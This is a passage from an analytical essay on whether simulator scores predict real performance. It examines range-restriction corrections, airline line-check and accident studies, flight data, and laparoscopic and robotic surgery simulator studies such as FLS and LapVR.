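Calculating u requires the scores of all the applicants, which usually only predictive studies have. Reviewers applied the average u from those studies to all the others. But about 80 percent of the studies in such reviews were concurrent, with employees hired on some other basis, such as an interview. Suppose an employer hires the better half of applicants by interview, and interview scores correlate 0.5 with a new test. The spread of test scores among those hired is still 92 percent of the spread among applicants, so u is only about 1.09. If the employer had used the test itself to choose the better half, u would have been 1.67. Using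 1.67 instead of 1.09 makes the test look much better than it is.

*Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists the revised validity estimates. The estimate for work samples, in which applicants do part of the job as a test, falls from 0.54 to 0.33, partly because it now rests on a newer collection of studies. The estimate for tests of general mental ability falls from 0.51 to 0.31. Work samples are the closest of these methods to a simulator check, so the drop in their estimate matters for anyone who cites the old figure in favour of simulators.

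Critics replied that concurrent and predictive studies find similar correlations, which suggests that range restriction affects both to a similar degree. In *A reply to commentaries on "Revisiting the design of selection systems"*, Sackett and colleagues answered that this combines predictive studies in which employers selected people using the test with those in which they didn't. An older review that separated them found average correlations for mental ability tests of 0.34 in concurrent studies, 0.30 in predictive studies without selection on the test, and 0.26 in predictive studies with it. This order is consistent with selection on a test restricting its range more. The critics also objected to leaving correlations uncorrected when the spread of applicants' scores is unknown, since some restriction is likely. Sackett and colleagues accept that this gives an underestimate, but expect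 it to be small in most cases. They still favour correcting when the necessary figures exist.

Schoen (2023), in *Hocus-pocus and hydraulics functions*, goes further and calls the use of corrected figures for selection dubious. Damos, a psychologist whom Carretta and Ree cite, had similarly objected that employers never test a completely unscreened population, so the uncorrected correlation is more accurate. This seems right about corrections to the general population, since an airline doesn't need to know how well its check would rank people who have never flown. But it does need to know how well the check ranks everyone who takes it, including those who fail, and the correlation among those who pass can understate that.

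Sackett and colleagues make the stronger argument about borrowed values of u. An airline or a surgical board has the scores of everyone who took its test, so it can calculate u directly instead of borrowing a value. It can then publish the correlation with and without the correction.

### What should count as good work?

None of these calculations tests whether the criterion is a good measure of real work. If it is a poor measure, a high correlation with it may not be evidence that the certification predicts professional judgment.

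Supervisors' ratings are the most common measure of job performance. Supervisors see people over months rather than minutes, but they also have favourites, and they may not see the decisions that matter. Carretta and Ree describe a rating form for fighter pilots with 31 items meant to cover eight aspects of performance. When raters used it on 171 pilots, a single factor accounted for 92.5 percent of the variation, so they were in effect giving each pilot one overall mark. A simulator score that predicted this mark might be predicting skill, judgment or popularity. Sackett and colleagues concede that supervisors' ratings may leave out important parts of performance, although most of what researchers know about predicting job performance is based on them.

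Using the same assessment form at work and in the simulator doesn't guarantee that it measures the same thing in both. In the study by Weersink and colleagues, senior doctors' written comments in the department were mostly about leadership and overall management, while comments in the simulator were more often about particular steps, such as starting a pacemaker sooner.

More objective measures can be worse. Carretta and Ree mention the percentage of flights that arrive on time as a possible criterion. But a captain who diverts around a storm or refuses to leave with a doubtful engine will arrive late, and so could score worse for using the judgment an airline most wants.

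Accidents are closer to what passengers care about, but they are too rare to be a reliable measure. If one pilot in 1,000 has an accident during a study, a study of 2,000 pilots will have about two accidents, and the result will depend on how those two pilots happened to score. Sorting people into two very unequal groups also shrinks the correlation. Carretta and Ree calculate that a correlation of 0.50 falls to 0.29 when the criterion is pass or fail and 90 percent pass. By the same reasoning, if one pilot in 1,000 has an accident, a correlation of 0.50 between test scores and an underlying tendency to have accidents would fall to about 0.05. The other pilot, the mechanics and the weather may also have had as much to do with an accident as the pilot being studied.

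Patient outcomes are less rare, but they depend on the anaesthetist, the nurses and how ill the patient was, as well as on the surgeon. Chance also affects a surgeon's results. Suppose one surgeon's patients have a 4 percent risk of a serious complication, another's have an 8 percent risk, and each surgeon does 50 similar operations a year. The first can expect two complications a year and the second four, but the second will have two or fewer in about 23 percent of years. Surgeons whose judgment other doctors trust may also have the worst results, because they are sent the hardest cases.

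Researchers can also have experts watch and rate a surgeon's work, but these ratings may not reflect the quality of the result. Atesok and colleagues report a study of simulated wrist fractures in which experts' ratings of surgical skill had no correlation with the strength of the repair. The influence of nurses or difficult patients could not explain this, because strength was a property of the repair itself. Atesok and colleagues recommend combining ratings with direct measurements, such as how accurately the surgeon lined up the bone and how much force the repair can bear, though it is harder to find a direct measurement for a decision not to operate.

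## Flight simulator checks and performance on the line

Premise 3 is that people who perform better in the simulator perform better in real work. This should be easy to test for pilots, because airlines check their captains in simulators and on ordinary flights year after year and could correlate the two sets of marks. Yet there is very little published evidence of this kind.

In *Best Practices in Pilot Selection*, a review for the FAA, Broach, Schroeder and Gildea (2019) examined 15 sets of tests that airlines and flight schools use to choose pilots. Researchers had mostly compared the scores with success in training, which could mean finishing flight school, passing in the simulator, or getting through the first 25 to 40 hours of airline flying with an instructor. Those hours are real work, but few and closely supervised. Broach and colleagues point out that success in training shows only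 that a pilot can fly at some minimally acceptable level. They call defining and measuring pilots' performance, in training and in operation, the most critical issue for future research.

They also explain that the evidence is thin because airlines treat their selection data as a competitive advantage and rarely publish them, and because it is hard to follow a pilot from selection through flight school and across a career. The review covers tests for choosing pilots, not the checks that pilots take once they have the job. But judging how well either kind of test predicts performance on the line requires a good record of how pilots fly there, and that record is missing.

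Success in training is an especially awkward measure for validating a simulator check, because airline pilots do much of their training in simulators. Broach and colleagues describe a study of 292 people in a five-stage selection process, in which a simulator exercise was among the better predictors of success in training. That result is useful to an airline that wants fewer trainees to drop out, but it may mean little more than that people who do well in one simulator also do well in another.

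Better measures are possible. When the FAA developed a selection test for air traffic controllers, researchers collected supervisors' ratings of working controllers and tested how they would deal with traffic in simulated scenarios. Among 1,029 controllers, the combined measure correlated at 0.51 with scores on a set of aptitude tests. Part of that measure was itself based on simulation, but the researchers had at least defined good work and tried to measure it. Broach and colleagues say the pilot community has given this less attention.

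### Applicants followed into the job

In Flight Safety Foundation's *Pilot Selection Systems Help Predict Performance* (2003), the psychologist Diane Damos describes research at two airlines that followed pilots beyond training. Qantas gave applicants a simulator test and later compared their scores with reports on their performance in operational flying. The two were correlated, though Damos doesn't say how strongly. Tests of hand-eye coordination did almost as well as the simulator test, so the simulator test may have mainly measured coordination. That would support premise 3 but not premise 4.

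The other airline was a European charter company. Researchers there studied 274 applicants, who flew a simulator check and filled in a personality questionnaire. About three years after hiring, the researchers used training records to classify pilots as performing at standard or below it. A formula combining the simulator check with earlier flying experience put 73.8 percent of them in the right group. Adding the personality questionnaire raised that to 79.3 percent.

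It is natural to read 73.8 percent as a good result, but the figure means very little without the share of pilots who turned out to be at standard. Someone who ignored the simulator and predicted that every pilot would be at standard would be right about exactly that share:

| Share of pilots at standard | Accuracy of predicting "at standard" for everyone | Gain from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 23.8 points |
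| 65% | 65% | 8.8 points |
| 74% | 74% | −0.2 points |
| 85% | 85% | −11.2 points |

Damos doesn't report the share. An airline would probably find most of the pilots it hired satisfactory, which would put the study towards the bottom of the table, but the researchers may have set the cutoff to make the groups closer in size.

A formula can also be useful when it is less accurate than the blanket guess. Suppose that 160 of 200 pilots are at standard and 40 are below it. A formula that flags 30 of the 40 weak pilots and 42 of the 160 good ones is right about 148 pilots, or 74 percent. The blanket guess that every pilot is at standard is right about 80 percent but finds no weak pilots. An airline offering extra training would much prefer the formula, but one that dismissed everyone the formula flagged would lose more good pilots than weak ones. To choose between these uses, an airline needs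 to know how many weak pilots the formula finds and how many good pilots it flags, which overall accuracy doesn't show.

There are other reasons for caution. The 73.8 percent figure is for the simulator check and flying experience combined, so some unknown part of it would have been available from the applicants' logbooks. If the researchers tested the formula on the same pilots they used to build it, as is common, it would probably do worse on new ones. Only pilots the airline hired could have a record three years later, so range restriction is also a problem. An airline's training records are likely to consist largely of later checks, many of them in simulators, so the study may have mostly predicted performance in simulators rather than on the line.

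On average, the successful pilots scored higher on the questionnaire's interpersonal scales and lower on its emotional scales. If this finding holds up, a pilot's standing with the airline depends partly on qualities that the simulator check missed.

These checks were also used to choose applicants, who had not yet trained in the airline's own aircraft and procedures. In the same article, a pilots' union official calls such checks "just snapshots" and notes that businesses coach applicants for them. The US airline Comair had dropped its simulator evaluation because it might not accurately show how well an applicant could fly the aeroplane. The studies of applicants can't show whether a proficiency check, which pilots take after training on the aircraft type, predicts line flying better or worse than these checks do.

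### Cadets and experienced pilots at three airlines

The best source of evidence on checks of working pilots is *Pilot experience and performance in an airline environment* (Todd and Thomas, 2013), a report for the Australian Transport Safety Bureau. Todd and Thomas collected marks from simulator checks and line checks at three airlines to find out whether cadets, whom an airline trains from scratch, fly as well as pilots who arrive with experience from elsewhere. Examiners marked each aspect of a flight from 1 to 5. Todd and Thomas counted a 1 as below standard, a 2 or 3 as meeting it, and a 4 or 5 as exceeding it.

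At Airline A, the cadets had an average of 246 flying hours when they joined, and the experienced entrants had 3,826. In the simulator, the experienced entrants were significantly more likely to exceed the standard on 7 of 17 measures. On instrument approaches, for instance, 91 percent of them exceeded it, compared with 69 percent of the cadets. On the line check, the groups differed significantly only on leadership, 1 of 14 measures. Nearly everyone at the three airlines met the standard in both settings, and the few at Airline C who failed items on a line check passed their next line check.

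Several explanations fit these figures. The most apparent is that a difference in ability showed up in the simulator but disappeared on real flights, which would weaken premise 3. The most mundane of the others explains a good deal of the result.

The simulator and line check forms at Airline A shared only three measures: technical knowledge, adherence to procedures, and communication. The groups did not differ significantly on these in either setting. None of the seven measures on which they differed in the simulator appears under the same name on the line check form. Cadets' weaker landings in the simulator couldn't show up on the line because the pilots were second officers, who relieve their colleagues during the cruise and don't land the aeroplane. The groups differed on 7 of 17 measures in the simulator and 1 of 14 on the line, but this doesn't show that any particular difference disappeared.

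The line check comparison also had much less statistical power, so it was less likely to detect a real difference. The simulator data covered 78 cadets and 395 experienced entrants, while the line data covered 22 and 175. For an engine failure in the cruise, 74.4 percent of cadets and 87.8 percent of experienced entrants exceeded the standard in the simulator. This easily met Todd and Thomas's threshold for significance, a probability below 0.01 of seeing a gap that large by chance if the groups were the same. With the line check sample sizes, the same percentages would give a probability of more than 0.08, and Todd and Thomas would have recorded no significant difference. Of the seven gaps in the simulator, only the one for instrument approaches would have had a fair chance of reaching the threshold in the smaller sample.

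Learning could explain some of the change too. The simulator session took place when pilots joined the airline, and the line check was the test that cleared them for ordinary flying, so the cadets may have caught up in between. At Airline B, where Todd and Thomas used checks from about five years after joining, cadets and experienced entrants barely differed in the simulator. This is consistent with cadets learning, but it doesn't show the same cadets improving. Airline B's pilots were a different group in a different role, and most of its experienced entrants had flown for airlines before.

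Finally, line flying may be easier. An ordinary flight seldom calls for the skills that distinguish a strong pilot from an adequate one, and examiners who watch uneventful flights may give nearly everyone a 4 or 5. There is some evidence for this from Airline B, where Todd and Thomas also compared pilots with fewer than 1,500 hours to those with more. In the simulator, 16 percent of the low-hour pilots and 69 percent of the others exceeded the standard for handling the aircraft. On the line check, they found no significant difference in handling. Only ten low-hour pilots took that check, but a gap of 53 percentage points would probably still have been visible.

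Pilots on the line can also avoid what they find difficult. In an earlier study, Todd and Thomas found that first officers with few hours kept the autopilot engaged until a significantly lower altitude than their more experienced colleagues. An examiner can require a pilot to fly by hand in a simulator check, but on a scheduled flight a pilot who is less sure of this skill can often leave more of the flying to the autopilot. That may be good judgment, but it means that a line check gives less information about how well the pilot flies by hand.

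At Airline C, the gap between cadets and experienced entrants was almost the same in the simulator and on the line for leadership and management, but not for landings. In leadership and management, 45 percent of cadets and 74 percent of experienced entrants exceeded the standard in the simulator, and 26 and 53 percent did so on the line. In landings, the two groups did not differ significantly in the simulator, but on the line 34 percent of cadets and 58 percent of experienced entrants exceeded the standard. An airline that relied on the simulator would have missed the cadets' weaker landings. On decision-making, the item closest to judgment, the groups did not differ significantly in either setting.

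Even the consistent gap in leadership marks may come from how examiners mark rather than how well pilots lead. Todd and Thomas warn that examiners tend to mark pilots according to their rank and experience, giving a cadet a 3 for a performance that would get an experienced first officer a 4. At Airline B, low-hour pilots seemed to get no marks above 3. A cadet's rank could shift marks in the same direction in both settings, like a resident's reputation in the study by Weersink and colleagues.

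Todd and Thomas argue that the cadets all passed and were therefore proficient, so cadets are a valid option for airlines. This reasoning is adequate for their purpose, but it can't help with premise 3, because it assumes that passing shows proficiency.

More importantly, premise 3 is about individuals, but the study compares groups. As with the students and surgeons in the earlier example, a gap between groups doesn't show that marks predict anything within them. The absence of a gap wouldn't count against premise 3 either, since cadets and experienced entrants could have the same average marks in both settings while each pilot's two marks agree perfectly. If the airlines can match each pilot's simulator and line marks, the correlation within each group would test premise 3 better than all the comparisons between groups.

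### Failed tests and later accidents

Some researchers have instead started from accidents and looked back at the pilots' test records. The most careful example is *Risk Factors Associated with Weather-Related General Aviation Accidents*, by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates aviation accidents in the United States. It covers 72 accidents in cloud or poor visibility between August 2003 and April 2004. General aviation is private and other flying outside the airlines and air taxis, so most of these pilots were very different from airline captains.

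The NTSB used a case-control design, comparing pilots who had an accident with similar pilots who did not. For each accident, investigators looked for other flights within 30 miles and 30 minutes of it, under the same flight rules and with the same number and type of engines. They found 135, and every pilot they contacted agreed to take part. The NTSB explains that researchers who study only accidents can mistake something common to most pilots for a cause. If 28 percent of accident pilots had poor test records, that rate might be unusually high or might be typical of pilots in general.

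General Aviation News (2005) reported that 28 percent of the accident pilots had low pass rates on their practical flight tests, compared with 16 percent of the other pilots. For written tests, the figures were 14 and 6 percent. In its *Safety Recommendation* (2005), a letter to the FAA, the NTSB concluded that failures on both kinds of test are associated with a higher risk of a weather accident.

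The association looks weaker after adjustment for other differences between the pilots. NTSB staff put the practical test pass rate into a statistical model with the pilots' age when they first qualified, their hours, their certificates, their accident history and several features of the flight. The pass rate was no longer significantly associated with accidents (p = 0.17), but lacking an instrument rating and learning to fly later in life were. With only 72 accidents, this is not strong evidence that test failures don't matter. But pilots with poor test records may have had more accidents because they had less training and supervision, rather than because of anything the test detected.

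Some of the gap between 28 and 16 percent could come from how the NTSB grouped the records. It counted a pass rate below 70 percent as low, across the tests for the private, instrument and commercial qualifications. If the rate is passes divided by attempts, a private pilot who fails once and then passes has a rate of 50 percent, while a commercial pilot who fails once and goes on to pass all three tests has a rate of 75 percent. The pilots without accidents held higher qualifications on average, so a single failure would have been less likely to put them in the low group.

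Even if the association is real and applies to every kind of accident, the test would not be a good way to predict which pilots will have one. By the NTSB's figures, about 1 in 330 active US pilots had an accident each year. If 16 percent of all pilots have low pass rates, and 28 percent of those who have accidents do, then roughly 5.3 in 1,000 pilots with low pass rates would have an accident in a year, compared with 2.6 in 1,000 of the others. Double the risk is serious, and would justify offering these pilots more training. But about 995 of every 1,000 pilots with low pass rates would get through the year without an accident, and 72 percent of the accidents would happen to the other pilots.

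The written test, like the overall mark in the Dublin surgical test, let strength in one area make up for weakness in another. On average, 12 of the 60 questions on the private pilot's test were about weather. A candidate could get all 12 wrong and still score 80 percent, which was above the pass mark of 70. The NTSB asked the FAA to require a minimum score on the weather questions. On the practical test, failing one area already meant failing the whole test.

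Other evidence on failures and accidents is less careful or less direct. Guy Brooking, a flight examiner for New Zealand's regulator, writes that pilots who needed several attempts to pass have a disproportionate share of accidents, and that this applies to airline checks as well as first licences. He calls it a global phenomenon. The NTSB's adjusted result is a good reason to be less sure than he is about the cause. FAA researchers compared pilots who took their private flying test between 1995 and 2007. Those tested by a flight school under its own authority later had about the same accident rate as those tested by an outside examiner. This is mildly reassuring about schools marking their own students, but it doesn't show whether test results predicted how pilots would later perform.

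### Colgan Air 3407 and Atlas Air 3591

In February 2009, a Colgan Air turboprop stalled on its approach to Buffalo, New York, and crashed. According to AVweb's *Overcoming Multiple Checkride Failures*, the captain had failed three flight tests before Colgan hired him and had told the airline about only one. He had two more training failures while flying for Colgan, which did not keep track of the total. The first officer also had a failure that the airline did not know about.

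Ten years later, an Atlas Air cargo jet dived into a bay near Houston. Investigators found that the first officer, who was flying, reacted wrongly after someone accidentally switched the aeroplane into the mode for abandoning a landing. He had a history of training failures at earlier airlines and had concealed parts of it from Atlas.

Each of these pilots had nevertheless passed the checks required to fly that day. They look like false passes, people who pass a test but would not perform safely in real work. Their earlier failures may have given a correct warning that the final passes then hid. Colgan's captain failed checks repeatedly and then mishandled a stall, a situation that pilots train for and examiners test.

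But two accidents can't show that failed checks predict accidents. We would also need to know how many pilots with the same number of failures are still flying safely, and accident investigations aren't designed to find that out. Suppose that 50 of an airline's 1,000 pilots have each failed five checks, and one of the 50 crashes. That pilot's record will look damning in the accident report, even though 49 colleagues with identical records still fly safely. These two accidents are also well known as examples because the pilots had failed so many checks, whereas accidents involving crews who passed every check first time aren't cited as lessons about failed checks.

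The cases do show that both airlines made decisions about a pilot without knowing the pilot's full record, so they could not have used the missing information even if it was valuable. After a FedEx accident in 2003, the NTSB had already recommended that airlines identify and monitor pilots who struggle in training. The US now has a Pilot Records Database for sharing records between employers. The FAA says that the database shows failed practical tests only from August 2010 onwards, and that users must request earlier ones separately.

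The response to Colgan may make it harder to learn how well checks predict performance on the line. AVweb reports that airlines have become very wary of hiring pilots with several failures. This may well be prudent, but if few such pilots reach an airline, researchers will have few to compare with their colleagues. And once a failure can end a pilot's career, an examiner may hesitate to record one, especially for a borderline performance.

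Congress responded mainly by raising the minimum experience for new airline first officers to 1,500 flying hours. Flying hours alone are no safeguard either. Todd and Thomas note that the crew of Air France 447, which crashed into the Atlantic a few months after the Colgan accident, had flown a great many hours.

### What flight data could add

Accidents are too rare to test premise 3 well, and line checks may be too easy. Recordings of ordinary flights offer another way to test it. Many airlines routinely analyse data from their aircraft, for example to find approaches that were too fast or too steep. Broach and colleagues cite these programmes as a model for a shared, confidential store of pilot selection data, and suggest that the Pilot Records Database could hold more detailed performance measures than "satisfactory" or "unsatisfactory".

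An airline could compare each pilot's simulator grades for flying an approach with how often the same pilot exceeded the airline's limits on real approaches over the following year. The 1-to-5 grades from evidence-based training would suit this comparison better than pass-or-fail results, since almost everyone passes. The airline would need to allow for weather and difficult airports, and to know which pilot was flying each approach.

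It would also need more than a year of flights. Suppose that pilots exceed a limit on 3 percent of approaches on average, that their true rates vary with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and that each pilot flies 150 approaches a year. The average pilot will have 4.5 such approaches. True differences between pilots contribute a variance of (150 × 0.01)², or 2.25, to the yearly counts. Luck contributes about 150 × 0.03 × 0.97, or 4.4. The reliability of one year's count is therefore

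2.25 / (2.25 + 4.4) ≈ 0.34

If simulator grades correlated at 0.5 with pilots' true rates, the airline would see a correlation of only 0.5 × √0.34, or about 0.29, and might conclude that its simulator check was poor. With four years of flights, the reliability would rise from 0.34 to 0.67 and the expected correlation to 0.41, if the pilots' true rates stayed the same.

Such data would capture some judgment as well as skill. If an approach is unstable and the airline's rules say to abandon it, the recording shows whether the crew did. But two pilots share every flight, and the recording doesn't show which of them noticed the problem, or whether the captain overruled a first officer who wanted to go around. A sensible decision to carry extra fuel or delay a departure would not appear in a count of unstable approaches.

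Flight data could show whether pilots who fly good approaches in the simulator also fly good approaches in real flights. But real emergencies are too rare to provide much data to compare with simulator grades for handling them, so the airline would still have to assume that a similar relationship holds for emergencies.

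## Surgical simulation and performance in the operating room

Researchers in medicine have done what airlines mostly haven't, which is to compare people's simulator scores with their work on the job. A meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies, covered 33 such comparisons from before March 2013. They involved 1,203 health professionals and students, and 24 of them included doctors in specialist training. The average correlation depended on what the researchers had measured at work:

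| Measure of real work | Studies | Correlation | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour with patients | 27 | 0.51 | 0.38 to 0.62 |
| Time taken | 7 | 0.44 | 0.15 to 0.66 |
| Patient outcomes | 5 | 0.24 | −0.02 to 0.47 |

With a correlation of 0.51, about 67 percent of people who score in the top half on the simulator would also be in the top half at work. With a correlation of 0.24, about 58 percent would. The interval for patient outcomes includes zero, so these studies don't establish that simulator scores predict them.

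Patients' results depend on the surgeon's technique, but also on the nurses, the patient's health and luck, so simulator scores would predict results less well than they predict technique. Suppose that the scores correlate at 0.51 with technique, that technique correlates at 0.4 with results, and that the scores are related to results only through technique. The correlation between scores and results is then 0.51 × 0.4, or about 0.20.

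Ratings of technique also resemble simulator scores, because a senior surgeon who marks a resident for quick, economical movements is judging much the same thing that simulators measure. An infection a week later is a different kind of evidence. But only five studies looked at outcomes, and the intervals overlap, so part of the drop may be due to chance.

The reviewers concluded that simulator tests with good supporting evidence may replace assessment at work for some procedural skills. This may be right if the aim is to measure technique, since three of the tests showed large correlations, but it is harder to accept if the aim is to protect patients.

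### The box trainer and the gallbladder

Researchers have compared the FLS box trainer with real operations several times. Steigerwald, in a thesis at the University of Manitoba, explains how the scoring works. Each task has a time limit, and the score is

score = time limit − time taken − penalties

with times in seconds. The limit for stitching a rubber drain and tying the knot inside the box is 600 seconds. Suppose a resident finishes in 200 seconds, places the stitch 3 millimetres off the marks, leaves a gap of 1 millimetre and ties a knot that slips, which costs 10 points. The score is 600 − 200 − 3 − 1 − 10, or 386. If the knot had come apart completely, the penalty would have been 20 points and the score 376. Under this scoring, a failed knot costs no more than working 20 seconds slower. A surgeon sewing up a patient's bowel should not make that trade.

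Most of these studies rated performance in the operation itself with a form called GOALS. A surgeon scores the resident from one to five on depth perception, use of both hands, efficiency, handling of tissue, and ability to finish without help. None of these items directly measures whether the resident made good decisions, so even a perfect correlation between FLS and GOALS would be evidence for premise 3 but not for premise 4.

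Early studies found high correlations between simulator scores and performance in the operating room. Steigerwald cites a 2004 study by Fried and colleagues that found a correlation of 0.81. Another team found a correlation of 0.77 among 40 people who had performed the FLS tasks and a real operation within the same six months. FLS scores still predicted GOALS scores after the team adjusted for experience. The best cutoff was an FLS score of 70, which correctly identified 91 percent of those who operated at the level of experienced surgeons and 86 percent of those who didn't.

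Those are good figures, but a score of 70 or more would be weaker evidence of expertise in a group with few experts. Suppose a hospital tests 100 residents, of whom 10 operate at the experienced level. About nine of the 10 would score 70 or more, but so would about 13 of the other 90, so more than half of those who reached the mark would not operate like an experienced surgeon. They might still be safe, since FLS is not meant to certify expertise. The team also chose the cutoff to fit its own 40 participants, so the cutoff would probably work less well on other people.

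The 40 ranged from first-year residents to fully trained surgeons, which helps to produce a high correlation, as in the earlier example of students and surgeons. A Manitoba study shows how much this can matter. Steigerwald, Park and colleagues (2014), in *Does laparoscopic simulation predict intraoperative performance?*, had 26 residents perform four of the FLS tasks and remove a patient's gallbladder under supervision. The thesis gives the results separately for juniors, in their first two years, and seniors:

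| Group | Residents | Average FLS score | Average GOALS score | Variation in GOALS that FLS explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 26 | 226.9 | 15.0 | 38.8% |
| Juniors | 16 | 189.8 | 11.5 | 0.4% |
| Seniors | 10 | 286.3 | 20.7 | 30.7% |

The share of variation explained is the square of the correlation, so the correlation for all 26 residents was about 0.62. Most of it comes from the gap between senior and junior residents, whom a hospital can already tell apart without a box trainer. The seniors had performed about 150 keyhole operations each on average and the juniors about five, and the seniors did far better on both measures. Based on the published averages and spreads, this gap alone would produce a correlation of about 0.57, even if FLS scores predicted nothing within either group.

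Among the seniors, the correlation was about 0.55, which would be useful if it were reliable. But with only 10 seniors, the 95 percent interval runs from about −0.12 to 0.88. The juniors showed essentially no correlation, although the true correlation could be as high as about 0.5.

The juniors also had a harder time because an average of 149 days separated their simulator session from their operation, compared with three days for the seniors, and they performed about two more operations in between. Nine of the 26 residents operated before they took the simulator test, so the study was only partly predictive. If a gallbladder looked too difficult for the resident at the start, the surgeons chose another patient. That was surely right for the patient, but it removed some cases that would have tested the resident's judgment.

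In a later study by the same group, *The Fundamentals of Laparoscopic Surgery and LapVR evaluation metrics may not correlate* (Steigerwald, Park and colleagues, 2015), 14 less experienced participants, all first-year residents, performed the FLS tasks and then removed the gallbladder of a live pig. In a human operation, a senior surgeon can distort a trainee's score by taking over when things go badly, but none did so here. The rater did not know the simulator scores. FLS scores explained none of the variation in how well the residents operated.

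The small sample explains the near-zero correlation better than the suggestion by Steigerwald and colleagues that the novices' abilities were too similar for the test to distinguish. With 14 people, a true correlation of 0.5 could easily produce a result near zero. The standard deviation of the novices' FLS scores was 60.6, not much below the 73.9 for the 26 residents in the other study. The novices' average GOALS score was also 21.5 out of 25, higher than the senior residents' average on patients, so either the pigs were easier to operate on or the raters were more lenient. Still, the group is right to warn programmes against using a brief simulator test to select surgical trainees.

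### A $2,000 box and a $100,000 machine

The 26 residents at Manitoba also took a test on LapVR, a virtual reality simulator. Steigerwald estimates that a box trainer costs about $2,000 and a virtual reality simulator $80,000 to $120,000, before maintenance. If a higher price meant greater realism, LapVR scores should have predicted the residents' performance in the operating room better than box trainer scores.

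Among 26 residents, scores on all four tasks from the Fundamentals of Laparoscopic Surgery (FLS) programme were related to GOALS scores, which rate laparoscopic skill in the operating room. Only two of the five tasks on the LapVR virtual reality simulator, clipping and knot tying, showed such a relationship. Senior residents did no better than juniors on the LapVR peg transfer task. Steigerwald and colleagues concluded that programmes should concentrate on the inexpensive FLS box trainer and that the LapVR "remains experimental" where money is short.

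This is sensible advice about what to buy, but it is weaker evidence than it looks about which simulator predicts better. LapVR had no overall score, so the researchers had to compare its tasks one at a time with an FLS total, which averaged out some of the luck on individual tasks. Even so, one LapVR measurement, the time a resident took to place clips, explained 39.7 percent of the variation in GOALS scores, slightly more than the whole FLS test. Among juniors, both explained almost none of the variation.

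Some of the LapVR figures look impressive only because the researchers used several measurements at once. Four measurements of moving virtual pegs explained 63 percent of the variation among the 10 seniors, but in a group that small, four columns of random numbers would explain 44 percent on average.

The comparison also provides little evidence about realism in the usual sense. The machine can simulate a whole gallbladder operation, but the researchers chose its basic exercises because these most resembled the FLS tasks, so both tests consisted of pegs, cutting and knots. The box used real instruments and thread, with real friction, while the machine drew the scene and imitated its feel, which such machines often do badly. The cheap simulator was therefore more realistic to handle. A designer who wants to test handling may do better to spend money on the feel of the instruments than on pictures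 of organs, though the pictures would matter much more in a test of whether a surgeon can recognise the right duct.

### Certification and injured bile ducts

The American College of Surgeons and the society that developed the test jointly described its purpose as ensuring that every surgeon who practises keyhole surgery has the minimum knowledge, judgment and technical skill for basic operations (ACS and SAGES, 2012). Gallbladder removal is among the most common of these operations, and its most feared complication is bile duct injury. One way to assess the test is therefore to check whether certified surgeons cause fewer of these injuries.

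*Threefold increased bile duct injury rate is associated with less surgeon experience* (2014) matched surgeons' FLS certification status with insurance claims for 53,632 gallbladder operations in 2009 and 2010. Certified surgeons had eight bile duct injuries, a rate of 0.47 percent, which was more than three times the 0.14 percent rate among uncertified surgeons, who had 74 injuries.

The study cannot establish whether FLS helps, does nothing or does harm. The American Board of Surgery had only just begun to require FLS, so certified surgeons were mostly new. They averaged six years in practice, compared with nearly 21 for the others, and the published comparison did not adjust for this. Eight injuries is also a small number, consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9 percent. To determine the effect of FLS, researchers would need to compare certified and uncertified surgeons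 with the same experience, which is now difficult in the United States because all new general surgeons must pass it.

The conference version, *Bile Duct Injury Prevention Requires a New National Training Paradigm* (2014), concluded more hopefully that FLS "seems to offset" inexperience for other complications, because their rates did not differ between the groups. This follows only if inexperienced surgeons without FLS would have had more of these complications, which the study could not test.

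Bile duct injuries are also very rare, and those that need another operation occur in 0.23 percent of cases, according to *Bile duct injury and morbidity following cholecystectomy* (2018). At that rate, a surgeon who removes 100 gallbladders a year would cause one about every four years. Researchers would need about 10,000 operations from each of two groups of surgeons to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that one group injures ducts twice as often as the other. No single hospital could supply that many, but a surgical board could obtain them from insurance records.

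There is also little reason to expect the box trainer to predict these injuries. FLS has no content specific to preventing them, and Behind the Knife's *Journal Review in Minimally Invasive Surgery* describes an analysis of 252 injuries that attributed 97 percent to visual illusion rather than poor manual skill.

Despite this, the board has kept the test. In *American Board of Surgery Update*, a May 2026 presentation to residency administrators, Jalbert-Gerkens listed FLS among the items residents had to submit before registering for that July's written exam. The board now also asks programmes to record when each resident passes, preferably by the second year.

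The American Board of Surgery relies partly on a statement from the resident's programme director that the resident's clinical judgment is good enough. From 2028, applicants must also submit a profile built from many short assessments of their work with patients. Seymour and colleagues propose using such assessments to compare residents who passed FLS early with those who passed late. That comparison will be hard to interpret, because keen residents and those in well-funded programmes probably complete FLS sooner. A better study would correlate FLS scores with later assessments among residents in the same year of training. This would test premise 3 directly, with hundreds of residents instead of 26.

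### Robotic surgery

The results for one common robotic operation are discouraging, even though robotic surgery ought to suit simulation well. The surgeon sits at a console and moves the instruments by remote control, feeling little of the patient's tissue, and a simulator can use the same console.

Arcamo, Murugappan and colleagues (2025), in *Determining the metrics of competence in robotic hysterectomy*, reviewed six studies on how to measure skill in robotic removal of the womb. In one of them, Berges and colleagues tested 21 trainees at Johns Hopkins on simulator exercises that experts had picked as most relevant. The supervising surgeon then rated each trainee's part in a real operation. Simulator scores correlated weakly and negatively with these ratings. The more advanced trainees had a lower median simulator score than the less advanced (78.8 versus 86.8), but the difference could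 have been due to chance.

With only 21 trainees, the weak negative correlation is compatible with a true moderate positive one, so it doesn't show that trainees who do badly in the simulator make better surgeons. The design also made prediction difficult, because trainees repeated the exercises until they passed before they operated, which removed the lowest scores. A trainee who passed on the first attempt and one who passed on the tenth could end up with the same score, so the number of attempts might have predicted performance in the operation better than the score did. A certificate that records only the final pass omits the number of attempts, and the final passes of the Colgan and Atlas pilots may have hidden the same information.

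### Training surgeons and predicting who is good

Surgical researchers often use "predictive validity" to mean either that simulator training improves surgeons or that simulator scores predict which surgeons are good, but evidence for the first claim is not evidence for the second. *Use of virtual reality simulation in surgical training* (2021) describes itself as a review of predictive validity, but its stated aim was to find out whether skills acquired in simulators improve operations. Arcamo and colleagues say two studies demonstrate predictive validity, but both are studies of training.

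Culligan and colleagues put 14 surgeons who had never trained on a robot through a simulator programme with benchmarks set by experts. The surgeons took an average of about 20 hours to complete it. They then performed the main part of a robotic hysterectomy in an average of 21.7 minutes. The experts took 20.2 minutes, and four surgeons who already did the operation unsupervised but had not used the simulator took 30.9 minutes.

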